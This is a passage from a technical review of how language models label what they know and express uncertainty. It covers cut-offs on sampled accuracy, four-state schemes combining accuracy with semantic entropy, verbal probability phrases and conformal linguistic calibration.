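Raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.7 on TriviaQA loses 5.4 points of correct answers and gains 6.4 points of correct refusals. The higher cut-off scores better only because the truthful rate counts the two equally. Weighting wrong answers and mistaken refusals differently would require separate counts, but these results combine them. The case against 0.9 is stronger because it loses more than half of the correct answers.

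The best cut-off can also depend on details of the training. Cheng and colleagues tried direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies. With the basic version, a cut-off of 0.5 gave a truthful rate of 74.3% and a cut-off of 1.0 gave 66.1%. After they added a small supervised term to the training objective, the rates were 72.4% and 77.9%, making 1.0 the better cut-off. The models trained at 1.0 had sometimes failed to reproduce the exact refusal sentence required for grading, and the extra term largely fixed this.

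A cut-off used to label training data is hard to change later. Cheng and colleagues addressed this by combining the datasets for all ten cut-offs and stating a confidence level in an instruction before each question. An operator could then make the model more or less cautious by changing the stated level. The combined model had a higher truthful rate than the models fine-tuned separately for each cut-off, across the cut-offs they compared. A model may have more trouble following levels that are missing from its training data. Moon trained a model with 7 billion parameters on two thresholds, and it did not follow other thresholds consistently. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes an earlier method that also failed to learn a consistent strategy, even though it drew targets from the full range during training.

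### Counting one right answer as knowledge

A common rule treats a question as known if at least one of K sampled answers is right. Yang and colleagues' cut-off of 0.1 is equivalent to this rule with ten samples. Dong and colleagues use K = 6 and give a statistical argument for it. They assume that a model with the relevant knowledge answers correctly at least half of the time. Six wrong answers in a row would then have a probability of at most 0.5⁶, or 0.016. This is below the usual 5% level, so six wrong answers are enough to reject the hypothesis that the model answers the question correctly at least half of the time.

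Five failures would also be enough, since 0.5⁵ is 0.031. A two-sided test needs at least six, but a one-sided test is right here because only a low success rate counts against knowledge. The extra sample does little harm, and the paper uses six partly to match an earlier method.

The more serious problem is that the argument covers only one of the two labels. Six failures are good evidence that p is below 0.5, but one success is very weak evidence that p is above it. The probability that a question gets the label "known" is 1 − (1 − p)^K:

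| Long-run accuracy (p) | K = 6 | K = 12 | K = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 26% | 46% | 64% |
| 0.1 | 47% | 72% | 88% |
| 0.2 | 74% | 93% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 98% | >99% | >99% |

The rule labels a question known if at least one of K sampled answers is correct. With six samples, a question that the model answers correctly 20% of the time is labelled unknown 26% of the time. More samples make this label more consistent, but they also lower the accuracy needed to count as known. With six samples, a question has an even chance of being labelled known if the model answers it correctly about 11% of the time. With twenty, about 3% is enough. The choice of K therefore sets an implicit cut-off. A cut-off of 11% is suitable only if the penalty for a wrong answer is about an eighth of the reward for a right one. The rule is also a poor fit for yes-or-no questions, because a model that guesses at random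 will get at least one of six right 98% of the time.

The table assumes independent samples, and two details of Dong and colleagues' set-up also affect the results. They sample at a temperature of 0.2, with a different worked example in the prompt each time. The low temperature makes the rule stricter than it looks. If a model chose between two one-token answers with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at temperature 1, the less likely one would appear only about once in a thousand samples at 0.2. The grader can make the rule more lenient, because it accepts any answer that contains the reference answer or is contained in it. If this loose match wrongly accepted 3% of answers, about 17% of the questions that the model always gets wrong would still count as known.

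Dong and colleagues also trained Llama3-8B with labels from 8, 10 and 12 samples and report no noticeable improvement over six. Average precision was 73.8% with six samples and 75.2% with twelve. Truthfulness, here meaning correct answers to known questions plus refusals of unknown ones, rose from 45.7% to 48.8%. If the number of samples also determined which test questions counted as known, some of that rise could come from the wider definition of "known".

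*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) calls knowledge "accessible" if at least one version of the prompt gets a correct answer. This rule makes more sense as a test of whether a model can produce an answer at all than as a statement to a user, because "I know this" would be misleading for an answer that is right one time in five. In the paper's tests, the labels became stable after about ten paraphrases, compared with those from the full set of thirty. This suggests that relatively few questions have a success rate so low that ten attempts would produce no correct answer. The label could help decide whether to try again with a different wording.

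### Three states in a chatbot

Mielke, Szlam and colleagues built an early three-state system in *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration* (2020). They used BlenderBot, a 2.7-billion-parameter chatbot designed for casual conversation, which answered only 4.8% of their TriviaQA questions correctly. Human annotators sorted its replies by whether they admitted not knowing, expressed uncertainty or sounded confident. Only 13.7% of the confident replies were right.

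The system works in four steps.

1. BlenderBot writes an answer in the usual way.
2. A calibrator, a small network trained on 50,000 questions and graded answers, reads BlenderBot's internal activations and estimates the probability that the answer is right.
3. Two cut-offs turn this probability into one of three control tokens, which stand for "don't know", low confidence and high confidence.
4. A fine-tuned version of BlenderBot receives the question, the first answer and the control token, and rewrites the answer with the requested degree of confidence.

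The rewriting model needed two stages of training. After the first, it could change its tone but often changed the answer too. When instructed to sound confident, it kept only 57% of the original model's correct answers correct. The second stage added the original answer to the input, along with a token for keeping the content the same, which raised the figure to 88%.

To choose the cut-offs, the researchers tried values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.025 on 1,000 questions and selected the pair that gave the highest accuracy among confident replies, which was 0 and 0.375. On the remaining 3,793 questions, the accuracy of confident replies rose from 13.7% to 38.9%, while their number fell from 1,062 to 72. Confident wrong answers fell from about 917 to 44, and confident right answers from about 145 to 28. The chatbot's overall accuracy hardly changed.

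With a lower cut-off of 0, the system never selected "don't know". The search scored cut-offs by the accuracy of confident replies, which hardly changes when a question moves between "don't know" and low confidence. The two states were also hard to tell apart, since many replies began with "I don't know, but" and then gave an answer. Annotators still judged some of the rewritten replies to be admissions of ignorance, although the system had requested low confidence. A search that also gave some value to abstention could have set the lower cut-off above 0, so that the system sometimes selected "don't know".

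The upper cut-off has problems too. Nothing in the objective rewards the system for giving confident answers more often, so tuning could in principle set the cut-off so high that almost no answer reaches it. The estimated accuracy of confident replies is also noisy. If they were as rare among the 1,000 tuning questions as in the final test, there were only about 19 of them, and a single answer could change their accuracy by five percentage points. Confident replies are also still badly calibrated, since 61% of them are wrong, although this is much better than before.

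### What binning discards

Dividing a score into states, or binning it, removes all differences within each state. If the scores are perfectly calibrated and spread evenly between 0 and 1, their Brier score is 0.167, compared with 0.25 for giving every answer a probability of 0.5. When each state stands for the average score within it, two equal-width states keep 75% of that improvement, three keep 89% and four keep 94%. A few states are therefore enough to keep most of the information, if the cut-offs are well spaced.

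Cut-offs based on costs often lose much of the improvement. In the same example, two states divided at 0.75 keep 56% of it, and two divided at 0.9 keep only 27%, because nearly all the questions fall into the lower state. A cut-off that works well for deciding whether to answer can therefore be poor for showing the user how likely the answer is to be correct.

Evidence from human forecasters suggests that the loss from rounding matters in practice. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) rounded 888,328 numerical forecasts of geopolitical events into categories matching common verbal expressions. This consistently made the forecasts less accurate, even with the expressions recommended to intelligence analysts.

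*Rescaling confidence* (2026) tested seven language models that stated their confidence on scales of different lengths. For every model, the scale from 0 to 5 was the worst at separating right answers from wrong ones. The scale from 0 to 20 was the best on average, and the usual scale from 0 to 100 did not beat it for any model. This supports using more than a handful of levels when a model reports a number. It is weaker evidence about grouping scores afterwards, since a model may choose its numbers differently when the scale changes.

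Because of sampling noise, ten samples per question can reliably support only about three states. A question that the model answers correctly 70% of the time has a 38% chance of getting eight or more right answers out of ten, which would put it above a cut-off of 0.75. At a long-run accuracy of 50%, the standard error of a ten-sample estimate is 0.16, so if states were much narrower than 0.3, questions would often land in the wrong one by chance.

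Binning also fixes in advance how heavily mistakes count against right answers. A state that begins at 0.75 suits a user for whom a mistake does three times as much harm as a right answer does good. A user for whom it does nine times as much harm needs to distinguish scores of 0.76 from scores of 0.95, but the phrase "I know this" covers both. If the system stores the original score with the phrase, its operator can move the cut-off later without sampling the answers again.

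## Combining two scores into four states

Sampled accuracy alone can't distinguish a model that repeats one wrong answer from one that gives a different wrong answer each time. Both score zero, although the first seems to have learned something false and the second to be guessing. A second score that measures how much the answers vary can separate these cases. One scheme that combines the two scores has four states and takes their names from earlier work, where they had different meanings.

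### Knowledge and honesty

*Learning to Trust Your Feelings* (Liang, Song and colleagues, 2024) classifies a model's replies by whether the model has the relevant knowledge and whether the reply honestly reflects that.

| | Honest reply | Reply that is not honest |
|---|---|---|
| **Model has the knowledge** | Gives the right answer | Gives a wrong answer |
| **Model lacks the knowledge** | Admits that it doesn't know | Makes up an answer |

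A model might have the knowledge to answer a question and still get it wrong, for reasons such as the randomness of sampling, an early mistake that the rest of the reply builds on, or flaws in fine-tuning.

To estimate what a model knows, Liang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write questions and reference answers from Chinese and English Wikipedia passages. They sampled five answers to each question and scored them for consistency. They counted an answer as correct if it scored above the 65th percentile and as incorrect if it scored below the 35th. They labelled a question as known if all five answers counted as correct, and as unknown if all five counted as incorrect. A linear probe then predicted the label from the model's activations at the last token of the question. Across five chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, the probes' best accuracy was above 85% in most set-ups.

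This suggests that the activations contain information about how well the model will answer. But the task was easier than it would be in practice, because questions with middling or mixed answers got neither label. The labels also come from percentiles, so "known" means only that the answers scored higher than most of the model's other answers, which doesn't guarantee they were right.

The researchers then built an annotation tool called DreamCatcher, which adds up four scores: the probe's output, the similarity of the sampled answers to one another, and two measures of their similarity to the reference answer. An answer counts as correct if its total is above the median. A question is "Known" if all its answers are correct, "Unknown" if they are all incorrect and "Mixed" otherwise. With a median cut-off, about half of the answers count as correct however good the model is. This probably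 explains why the five models have such similar results, with 45 to 52% of questions known, 40 to 45% unknown and 8 to 10% mixed.

The tool agreed with a human annotator on 81% of 200 items (86% of the English ones and 77% of the Chinese ones). The annotator accepted 77% of the answers that the tool marked correct. This comparison covered only whether answers were correct, so it doesn't show whether the tool can recognise knowledge or honesty.

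DreamCatcher's categories match only three of the four cells in the table. "Known" goes with giving the right answer, "Mixed" with having the knowledge but giving a wrong answer, and "Unknown" with making up an answer. No category matches the fourth cell, where the model lacks the knowledge but is honest. Admitting ignorance is a reply the researchers wanted to teach the model.

They taught it with reinforcement learning from knowledge feedback (RLKF). They prompted the model for some replies that expressed uncertainty, and trained a reward model to rank these against ordinary answers. Right answers rank first, then uncertain replies, then wrong or made-up answers. Known questions have only the first two kinds of reply, unknown questions have only the last two, and mixed questions have all three. For all five models, the reward model was least accurate on mixed questions, at 58 to 78%, which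 fits with how hard it is to decide what a model knows when its answers vary.

After RLKF, average scores on eight tests of knowledge and reasoning rose by 0.5 to 3.2 percentage points. Scores on TruthfulQA rose for four of the five models, by up to 5.4 points, and fell slightly for the fifth. Neither result measures how often the models replied that they didn't know when asked the questions DreamCatcher had labelled unknown.

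### A rule for all four cells

Dong and colleagues adopted the four-way division but compute every state from sampled answers. Their rule asks whether sampled accuracy is above zero and whether semantic entropy is zero:

| | Semantic entropy = 0 | Semantic entropy ≠ 0 |
|---|---|---|
| **Sampled accuracy > 0** | Have knowledge and honesty | Have knowledge but not honesty |
| **Sampled accuracy = 0** | Not have knowledge but honesty | Not have knowledge and not honesty |

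One right answer in six is enough for the label "have knowledge", for the statistical reason given in the previous section. The rule requires a reference answer, which is not available in use, so a state estimator predicts the label from the question instead.

The paper's formula for semantic entropy adds up the raw probabilities of the sampled answers. For the rule to work, these probabilities have to be rescaled to add up to 1 or replaced with counts, because otherwise six identical answers would not generally give an entropy of zero. With either correction, the entropy is zero exactly when all the answers fall into one group, so the choice between counts and probabilities doesn't affect the state.

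Five sets of six answers show how the rule behaves:

| Six sampled answers | Sampled accuracy | Semantic entropy | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| All right | 1 | 0 | Have knowledge and honesty |
| Five right, one wrong | 0.83 | 0.45 | Have knowledge but not honesty |
| One right, five with the same wrong answer | 0.17 | 0.45 | Have knowledge but not honesty |
| The same wrong answer six times | 0 | 0 | Not have knowledge but honesty |
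| Six different wrong answers | 0 | 1.79 | Not have knowledge and not honesty |

A model that is right five times in six gets the same label as a model that is right once in six, though anyone deciding whether to trust the answer would want to treat these cases differently. If the six samples are independent, a question that the model answers correctly 90% of the time has a 47% chance of being labeled "Have knowledge but not honesty", and so does a question that it answers correctly 10% of the time. Taking more samples makes this worse. With ten, the chance is 65% for both questions.

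A single stray answer can also change the state. If a model gives five right answers and one wrong one, its label no longer credits it with honesty. If it gives the same wrong answer five times and the right answer once, both parts of its label change, from "Not have knowledge but honesty" to "Have knowledge but not honesty". Dong and colleagues' low sampling temperature makes stray answers less common, but the rule does not discount those that remain.

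The stray answer can even be correct. In the BSkyB example, the test for shared meaning put "1998" and "1 October 1998" in different groups. Dong and colleagues' loose grader could mark all six such answers as right while the entropy is above zero, and the model would then be labelled "not honest" because it gave the full date once.

Fixing the rule would require raising the accuracy cut-off as well as allowing a little entropy. With an entropy cut-off of 0.5 nats, five right answers and one wrong one would fall into "Have knowledge and honesty", which seems reasonable. But so would one right answer and five identical wrong ones, since the entropy is 0.45 in both cases.

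### Why agreement is not honesty

When a model lacks the knowledge, Liang and colleagues consider it honest if it admits that it doesn't know, whereas Dong and colleagues' rule classifies it as "honest" if it repeats one wrong answer.

Dong and colleagues use sampled accuracy to measure whether the model has the knowledge, and semantic entropy to measure its answering behaviour. When the entropy is zero, all the sampled answers have the same meaning, and they call the model completely certain. A model that repeats a wrong answer lacks the correct knowledge but "converges on a single interpretation".

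Honesty depends on how a statement relates to what the speaker takes to be true, but agreement only compares the speaker's statements with one another. A person who sincerely believes something false will give the same answer whenever asked, and we wouldn't call that person dishonest. A model trained to give a particular false answer would also repeat it, with an entropy of zero, even if its activations showed that it encoded the right one. Variation between answers isn't evidence of dishonesty, because a model that gives two dates equal probability will produce both under random sampling.

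The sampling prompt also gives the model little opportunity to be honest in Liang and colleagues' sense, because it asks for an answer and shows one worked example without inviting the model to say that it doesn't know. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* retested questions that Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B had answered wrongly, varying the wording, instructions and sampling settings. When all the instructions asked only for an answer, the models were wrong every time without expressing uncertainty on 36% of these questions. On another 2%, they never gave the right answer but expressed uncertainty at least once. With an added instruction to say "I don't know" if uncertain, these figures became 4% and 32%. One uncertain reply was enough to move a question from the first group to the second, so the models didn't necessarily admit ignorance reliably. But many of the apparently confident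 errors depended on whether the prompt invited the model to admit uncertainty.

If a model replied "I don't know" all six times, its sampled accuracy would be zero and, assuming the replies fell into one group, so would its entropy. The rule would correctly label this "Not have knowledge but honesty", but it would give the same label to a model that repeated a false date six times.

A more accurate name for the repeated false date is "self-consistent error". Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) use this term in *Too Consistent to Detect* when a model's temperature-zero answer is wrong and fifteen further samples all have the same meaning. They tested nine Qwen2.5 and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. On the science questions of SciQ, the larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. If this pattern continues, the state that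 Dong and colleagues associate with honesty will account for a growing share of models' errors.

It is also the hardest state to warn about. Tan and colleagues measured how well semantic entropy separates right answers from each kind of error in four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Its AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92 for inconsistent errors and 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent ones. It can do worse than chance because right answers sometimes vary a little, while self-consistent errors by definition do not. A probe trained on graded answers from the same dataset did better on self-consistent errors, at 0.75 to 0.86. A second model may also help, since Llama-3.1-70B repeated Qwen2.5-14B's self-consistent errors on only 9.6% of the questions that produced them.

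Other studies have found the same weakness. Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Energy*, report that in some datasets the model was wrong on nearly half of the questions where all its sampled answers agreed. Semantic entropy is always zero on these questions, so its AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones is 0.5. Using the raw values that a model computes before converting them to probabilities raised the AUROC to between 0.59 and 0.67. On TruthfulQA's common misconceptions, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) measured an average entropy of 0.060 for right answers and 0.115 for wrong ones, a gap too small to detect wrong answers reliably.

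The other three states would also be clearer with names that describe the samples: "always right", "sometimes right" and "wrong in different ways". A misleading name could do some harm if a model draws on the meaning of such phrases, as Dong and colleagues argue, and renaming the states would do no harm if it doesn't.

### What the second score adds

The plainer names also show that the rule depends on semantic entropy less than the table of four cells suggests. If the grader and the grouping test make no mistakes, semantic entropy adds information only when every answer is wrong. When at least one answer is right and all the answers mean the same thing, they must all be right, so sampled accuracy alone separates "always right" (an accuracy of 1) from "sometimes right" (anything between 0 and 1).

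Distinguishing scattered guesses from self-consistent errors may still be useful. Sampling again can expose scattered guesses, but it will probably repeat a self-consistent error, so detecting that error requires information from outside the model. The four states are therefore three ranges of accuracy, with the lowest range split in two.

The full entropy value contains more information than whether it is zero. In *UALIGN*, Xue, Mi and colleagues (2024) put both scores into the prompt as numbers and explain the benefit with a case in which 40% of the answers are right. With ten samples, if the six wrong answers all differ, the right answer is the most common one and the entropy is 1.75 nats. If the six wrong answers are identical, that wrong answer is the most common one and the entropy is 0.67 nats. Dong and colleagues' rule gives both cases the same label, but a model given both numbers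 could in principle learn to give the most common answer in the first case and to be more careful in the second.

Xue and colleagues tested how much each score contributes by training models without it. They sampled ten answers per question to build the training data, and trained small estimators to predict the scores when the model is in use. The table gives precision followed by truthfulness, in percent. The "familiar" columns are averages over test questions from the three datasets used in training. The models had not trained on the LSQA dataset.

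| Scores in the prompt | Llama-3-8B, familiar | Llama-3-8B, LSQA | Mistral-7B, familiar | Mistral-7B, LSQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 70.72 / 43.71 | 79.56 / 55.88 | 69.83 / 41.79 | 76.29 / 52.89 |
| Sampled accuracy only | 70.16 / 44.25 | 76.14 / 54.43 | 68.43 / 40.56 | 75.34 / 50.15 |
| Semantic entropy only | 67.45 / 41.01 | 74.25 / 52.06 | 65.52 / 38.83 | 73.15 / 47.06 |

(The paper prints 70.82 for Mistral's average precision with both scores, but the three results behind it average 69.83.)

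For Llama on familiar datasets, removing entropy lowers precision by 0.56 percentage points and raises truthfulness by 0.54, so entropy makes no clear difference there. It looks more useful elsewhere. Removing it lowers both measures by a little over one point for Mistral, and on LSQA the drops for the two models range from 1.0 to 3.4 points. LSQA has only 1,025 questions, so each truthfulness figure has a standard error of about 1.6 points, and the smaller differences there could be noise. Removing sampled accuracy lowers results more than removing entropy does in every column.

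The reward models, which judged whether an answer was right, show a similar pattern. Xue and colleagues tested them on four datasets for each of the two language models. Adding entropy to sampled accuracy improved the judgments in seven of the eight comparisons, by 0.3 to 3.0 percentage points. Adding entropy alone made them worse in three, as one would expect, because entropy is zero both when a model is always right and when it always makes the same mistake.

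These results support using entropy to supplement sampled accuracy, at least when the model receives both as numbers. They don't show that Dong and colleagues' four labels work better than three. To test that, one could merge the two states in which every answer is wrong, retrain the model and see whether it does worse.

Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Know More, Know Clearer*, combine two scores into three states instead. They sample 16 answers to a question and average their accuracy and uncertainty, which is higher when the model gave its own tokens low probabilities. They then prompt the model to use these averages to label the question "mastered", "confused" or "missing". The names don't imply that the model is honest or dishonest, and one stray answer needn't change the label. But because the model chooses the label without fixed cut-offs, other researchers can't work out the state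 from the scores alone.

Their scheme also has no obvious place for self-consistent errors. It describes "missing" knowledge as scattered answers with high uncertainty, whereas a repeated mistake can have low uncertainty and an accuracy of zero. Chen and colleagues found that in several model families, average accuracy falls steadily as uncertainty rises, which suggests that the two scores largely overlap. But they averaged over many questions at each level of uncertainty, which hides the individual questions on which a model is confidently wrong.

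## Choosing the words for each state

A label such as "always right" is good enough for training data, but a phrase shown to users has to match the probability that the model is right. Designers can find out what a phrase conveys by asking people what probability it suggests to them.

### What people understand by a phrase

In the usual survey, readers give the probability, from 0 to 100%, that they think a phrase such as "likely" or "doubtful" expresses. The average or median of their answers gives the phrase a numerical meaning, and the spread shows how much readers disagree.

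*The Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities* (Vogel, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2022) pooled 21 studies published between 1967 and 2018 and calculated averages for the 35 phrases that appeared in at least four of them. The averages run fairly evenly from 7% for "impossible" to 95% for "definite", with "perhaps" at 50%. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combined these results with three older studies to make a lookup table of 115 phrases. The table gives only averages, so the medians and spreads below come from a separate survey of 123 people, reported in *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (Sileo and Moens, 2022).

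| Phrase | Average in the lookup table | Median in the survey | Spread in the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 92.0% | 95% | ±10.9 |
| Very likely (survey: "highly likely") | 85.3% | 90% | ±8.4 |
| Probable | 68.2% | 70% | ±14.7 |
| Likely | 65.5% | 70% | ±11.3 |
| Better than even | 58.0% | 60% | ±9.1 |
| Doubtful (survey: "we doubt") | 25.0% | 20% | ±16.9 |
| Unlikely | 19.8% | 20% | ±15.0 |
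| Improbable | 14.5% | 10% | ±17.5 |

The two sources agree to within five percentage points, but individual readers differ much more. Vogel and colleagues cite a study in which people's estimates for "likely" ranged from 50% to 95%. In their own analysis, the average estimate differed significantly between studies for 29 of the 35 phrases. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), people use and understand "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%.

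Much of this variation is between people. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review, reports that most people each interpret a phrase fairly consistently, so one reader may always take "likely" to mean at least 50% and another at least 75%. People also read the same phrase as a higher probability when it describes a common event rather than a rare one, and when the consequences are severe. A phrase that suits a score on trivia questions may therefore suggest a different probability on medical ones.

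### How many states readers can tell apart

The spread in the probabilities users attach to each phrase limits how many phrases are worth using. Suppose one user reads "likely" and another reads "highly likely". If each spread is the standard deviation of a bell curve, the first user will have the higher probability in mind about 8% of the time. The order is reversed 36% of the time for "highly likely" and "almost certain", and 25% of the time for "better than even" and "likely". Using either of these last two pairs to describe two states tells users little about the difference between the states.

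Phrases that are further apart work better. With "almost certain", "likely", "about even" (median 50%, spread 4.9) and "unlikely", the chance of a reversal is between 3% and 6% for each neighbouring pair. The bottom of the scale has little room for a fifth phrase, because "highly unlikely" has a median of 5% but a spread of 17.3, and would rank above "unlikely" about a quarter of the time. These figures are rough, especially near the ends of the scale, where the real distributions can't be symmetrical.

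*Verbal Probability Terms for Communicating Clinical Risk*, a systematic review, used a different method and reached a similar number. It found five terms that both laypeople and healthcare professionals interpreted reliably. Ten sampled answers can support only about three states, so sampling noise will usually limit the number of states before the vocabulary does.

### What models mean by the same words

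Early language models performed near chance at matching these phrases to probabilities. Sileo and Moens gave GPT-2 and RoBERTa, with about 125 million parameters each, a situation and a conclusion with a known probability. The models had to choose between a phrase that matched the probability and one that was at least 40 percentage points off. For example, if a man in a white shirt is taking a picture, it is "certain", not "unlikely", that a man is taking a picture. GPT-2 chose correctly 46% of the time and RoBERTa 53%, while guessing would give 50%. Two researchers scored about 90% on the same task.

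Recent models do much better when asked what a phrase means. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) asked 19 models to assign probabilities to 11 phrases, ten times each. On average, the models ranked the phrases in the same order as people do, but gave most of them somewhat higher probabilities. The largest gap was for "possible", at about 51% for the models and 37% in the human studies used for comparison. A user who reads "unlikely" will therefore tend to assume a lower probability than the model would assign to it.

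The same study also had models choose a phrase for a number and then, in a separate query, turn that phrase back into a number. The average difference from the original number was 4.5 points for GPT-5.5 and 6.6 points for Claude Opus 4.5. It was 27.0 points for Mistral-7B and 27.7 for Llama3-8B, which is worse than the 25 points expected from answering 50 every time. Much of the research on training models to use knowledge states relies on models of about this size, so it would be risky to assume that these models attach the usual meaning to a phrase before training.

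Knowing what a phrase means doesn't guarantee using it well. Duan and colleagues tested use. They gave models a list of phrases and prompted them to work some into their answers. They then fitted a value c to each phrase so that the values predicted, as well as possible, which answers were right. For each answer, the fitting minimises

−z log c − (1 − z) log(1 − c)

where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is averaged if the answer contains several phrases. For a phrase that always appears alone, the best value is simply the share of those answers that are right. (An extra term pulls the values of similar phrases together, which helps with rare ones.) On the science questions of SciQ, some of the values for GPT-4o were very different from the human ones:

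| Phrase | GPT-4o, fitted to correctness | Human average |
|---|---|---|
| Absolutely certain | 1.000 | 0.920 |
| Confident | 0.839 | 0.900 |
| I think | 0.710 | 0.630 |
| Almost certain | 0.677 | 0.920 |
| Very likely | 0.355 | 0.853 |
| Likely | 0.000 | 0.655 |

The GPT-4o values have probably been rescaled. Taken literally, the last row would mean that GPT-4o was always wrong when it wrote "likely". Every GPT-4o value in the paper's comparison is also a multiple of 1/31, to three decimal places. This would happen if the fitted values were rounded to two decimals and then stretched so that the lowest became 0 and the highest became 1. In that case, the original values for "likely" and "absolutely certain" were only 0.31 apart. The order of the phrases is safer evidence than the numbers, but it is still odd, because "I think" went with right answers more reliably than "almost certain" did.

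The mismatch also depends on the subject. When Duan and colleagues scored GPT-4o's answers with the human values, the AUROC on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, was 0.41, worse than chance. Fitted values raised it to about 0.6. On SciQ, the human values separated right answers from wrong ones better than semantic entropy did, with an AUROC 5.6 percentage points higher.

In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) studied hedging in ordinary replies, without a fixed list of phrases. They trained a small model on human ratings to convert a hedged sentence into a confidence score, and used it to score answers to SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions. Without special instructions, most models' hedging was a poor guide to whether the answer was right. Instructing Claude Sonnet 4 to hedge when uncertain raised its AUROC from 0.616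 to 0.818 and cut the average gap between its expressed confidence and its accuracy from 54 to 20 percentage points. The same instruction barely helped GPT-5, whose AUROC rose from 0.504 to 0.528.

The human ratings behind these scores look more consistent than they were. Tao and colleagues kept only about a quarter of the 50,000 ratings they collected, mainly by discarding those more than one standard deviation from the average for that level of confidence. This removed careless answers, but also some genuine disagreement. They accept that "I believe the answer is apple" could reasonably mean 30% or 70% confidence.

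These results favour computing a score first and using software to pick the phrase from human data, rather than asking the model to choose its own hedge. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* does this, using phrases based on Vogel and colleagues' averages, while Yang and colleagues use a set of six phrases.

Another problem is that a second model reading a state such as "probably 1998" may replace the stated uncertainty with its own opinion about 1998. Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, showed 94 people and 10 models sentences such as "Sonia believes it is unlikely it will rain today" and asked how probable Sonia thought it was. Seven of the models answered much as people did. But when the sentence was about a checkable fact, whether the fact was true affected the models' answers far more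 than people's.

### Five ways to word a state

The examples in this table all describe a company that the model believes was launched in 1998.

| Format | Example | Cost to the reader | Cost to the model or its builder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain label | "Known: 1998" | Hides how often "known" answers are wrong | Very low, and software can read it easily |
| First-person sentence | "I'm fairly confident that it launched in 1998" | More to read, and an uncertain strength | A few more tokens |
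| Hedge inside the claim | "It probably launched in 1998" | Easy to overlook | A separate score for every claim in a long reply |
| Percentage | "1998 (about 75%)" | May look more precise than it is | A well-calibrated score |
| Less specific claim | "It launched in the late 1990s" | Loses detail the user may need | Many samples and several further model calls |

A plain label suits logs, training data and software that acts on the state. But users are likely to read it as a strong claim, since the closest phrase in the lookup table, "I know it's", averages 90%.

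First-person sentences make clear that the doubt is the model's and that the fact itself may be well established. They work better for high scores than for low ones. In the lookup table, "fairly confident" is 76% and "I think it's" is 63%, but "not sure" is still 42% and "don't know" is 43%. Those last two values probably come from a study that used a seven-point scale, which Duan and colleagues converted to run from 0 to 1. Someone with no idea how to rate "don't know" might choose a point near the middle, so 43% is a poor guide to how often an answer after "I don't know" would be right.

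A hedge inside the claim can mark the one doubtful detail in a long reply, but it is easily lost in a summary. Belem and colleagues asked ChatGPT to write headlines for two passages that both called a finding "probable". Its headlines said that scientists "conclude" that human activity is the main driver of climate change, but that a link between early vaccination and autism is "possible".

Percentages avoid the problem of vocabulary, but a score of 0.7 from ten samples is too noisy to distinguish 70% from 60%. A phrase with a range is a good compromise. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) showed 924 people sentences from US intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the writers had in mind. They scored each answer by dividing its overlap with the phrase's official range by the total span of the two ranges. An answer of 1–15% for "very unlikely",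 officially 5–20%, scores 10/19, or 53%.

Average overlap was 32% when people saw only the phrase and 66% when the official range followed it in brackets. A link to a table of definitions, or a note that appeared when people hovered over the phrase, made no substantial difference. So a chatbot should print the range next to the phrase, because most users won't open a page that explains it.

Numbers may be harder for the model to use than words. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik, 2026) found that in models with up to 12 billion parameters, inserting "possibly" into factual statements improved calibration more consistently than inserting a low percentage did.

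### Less specific claims

The remaining format keeps the tone confident but makes the claim less specific. In *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, Jiang, Liu and Van Durme describe a model that is asked for the largest US city and is uncertain whether it is Los Angeles, New York or Chicago. The model could answer "possibly Los Angeles", decline to answer, or answer "a coastal city", which is true of both Los Angeles and New York. Their method has four steps.

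1. Sample 100 answers and group them by meaning.
2. Start with the largest group and keep adding others, those closest in meaning first. This gives a series of growing sets, each covering a larger share of the samples.
3. For each set, have a language model write a claim that fits every answer in the set and none of the others.
4. Use separate questions with reference answers to find what share of the samples, λ, a claim must cover to keep the error rate R(λ) below a chosen limit ε.

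The last step comes from conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods that use graded examples to guarantee a limit on errors. The guarantee has the form

P(R(λ) ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

where δ is the accepted risk that the calibration questions were misleading. It applies to the average over similar questions, so any single claim can still be wrong.

SimpleQA includes a question about where the performer Pepi Litman was born. The model's first answer, Kyiv, was wrong. Its next claim, "a major cultural and historical center in central or eastern Ukraine", was also wrong, but removing "central or eastern" made it true. With less specific answers like this, Llama3-8B gave a larger share of true replies on SimpleQA than GPT-4o did with ordinary answers (38.2%). However, Llama3-8B didn't do this alone, because GPT-4o wrote the vaguer claims.

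The method also produced more true replies on SimpleQA than abstention based on the same 100 samples. But this comparison counts a vague true claim the same as an exact one. Jiang and colleagues measured informativeness separately, and it fell steadily as the claims covered more of the samples. Whether the extra true replies are worth the lost detail depends on the user. "The late 1990s" may be enough for a conversation about the company, but someone who has to enter the year in a form can't use it.

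A vague claim also hides both the model's uncertainty and its best guess. The method can't fix self-consistent errors. If all 100 samples give the same wrong year, there are no other answers to include, so the reply will be precise and wrong. To reduce computation, Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to rewrite claims directly, without sampling 100 answers each time.

### Phrases for scores of 0.95, 0.6 and 0.2

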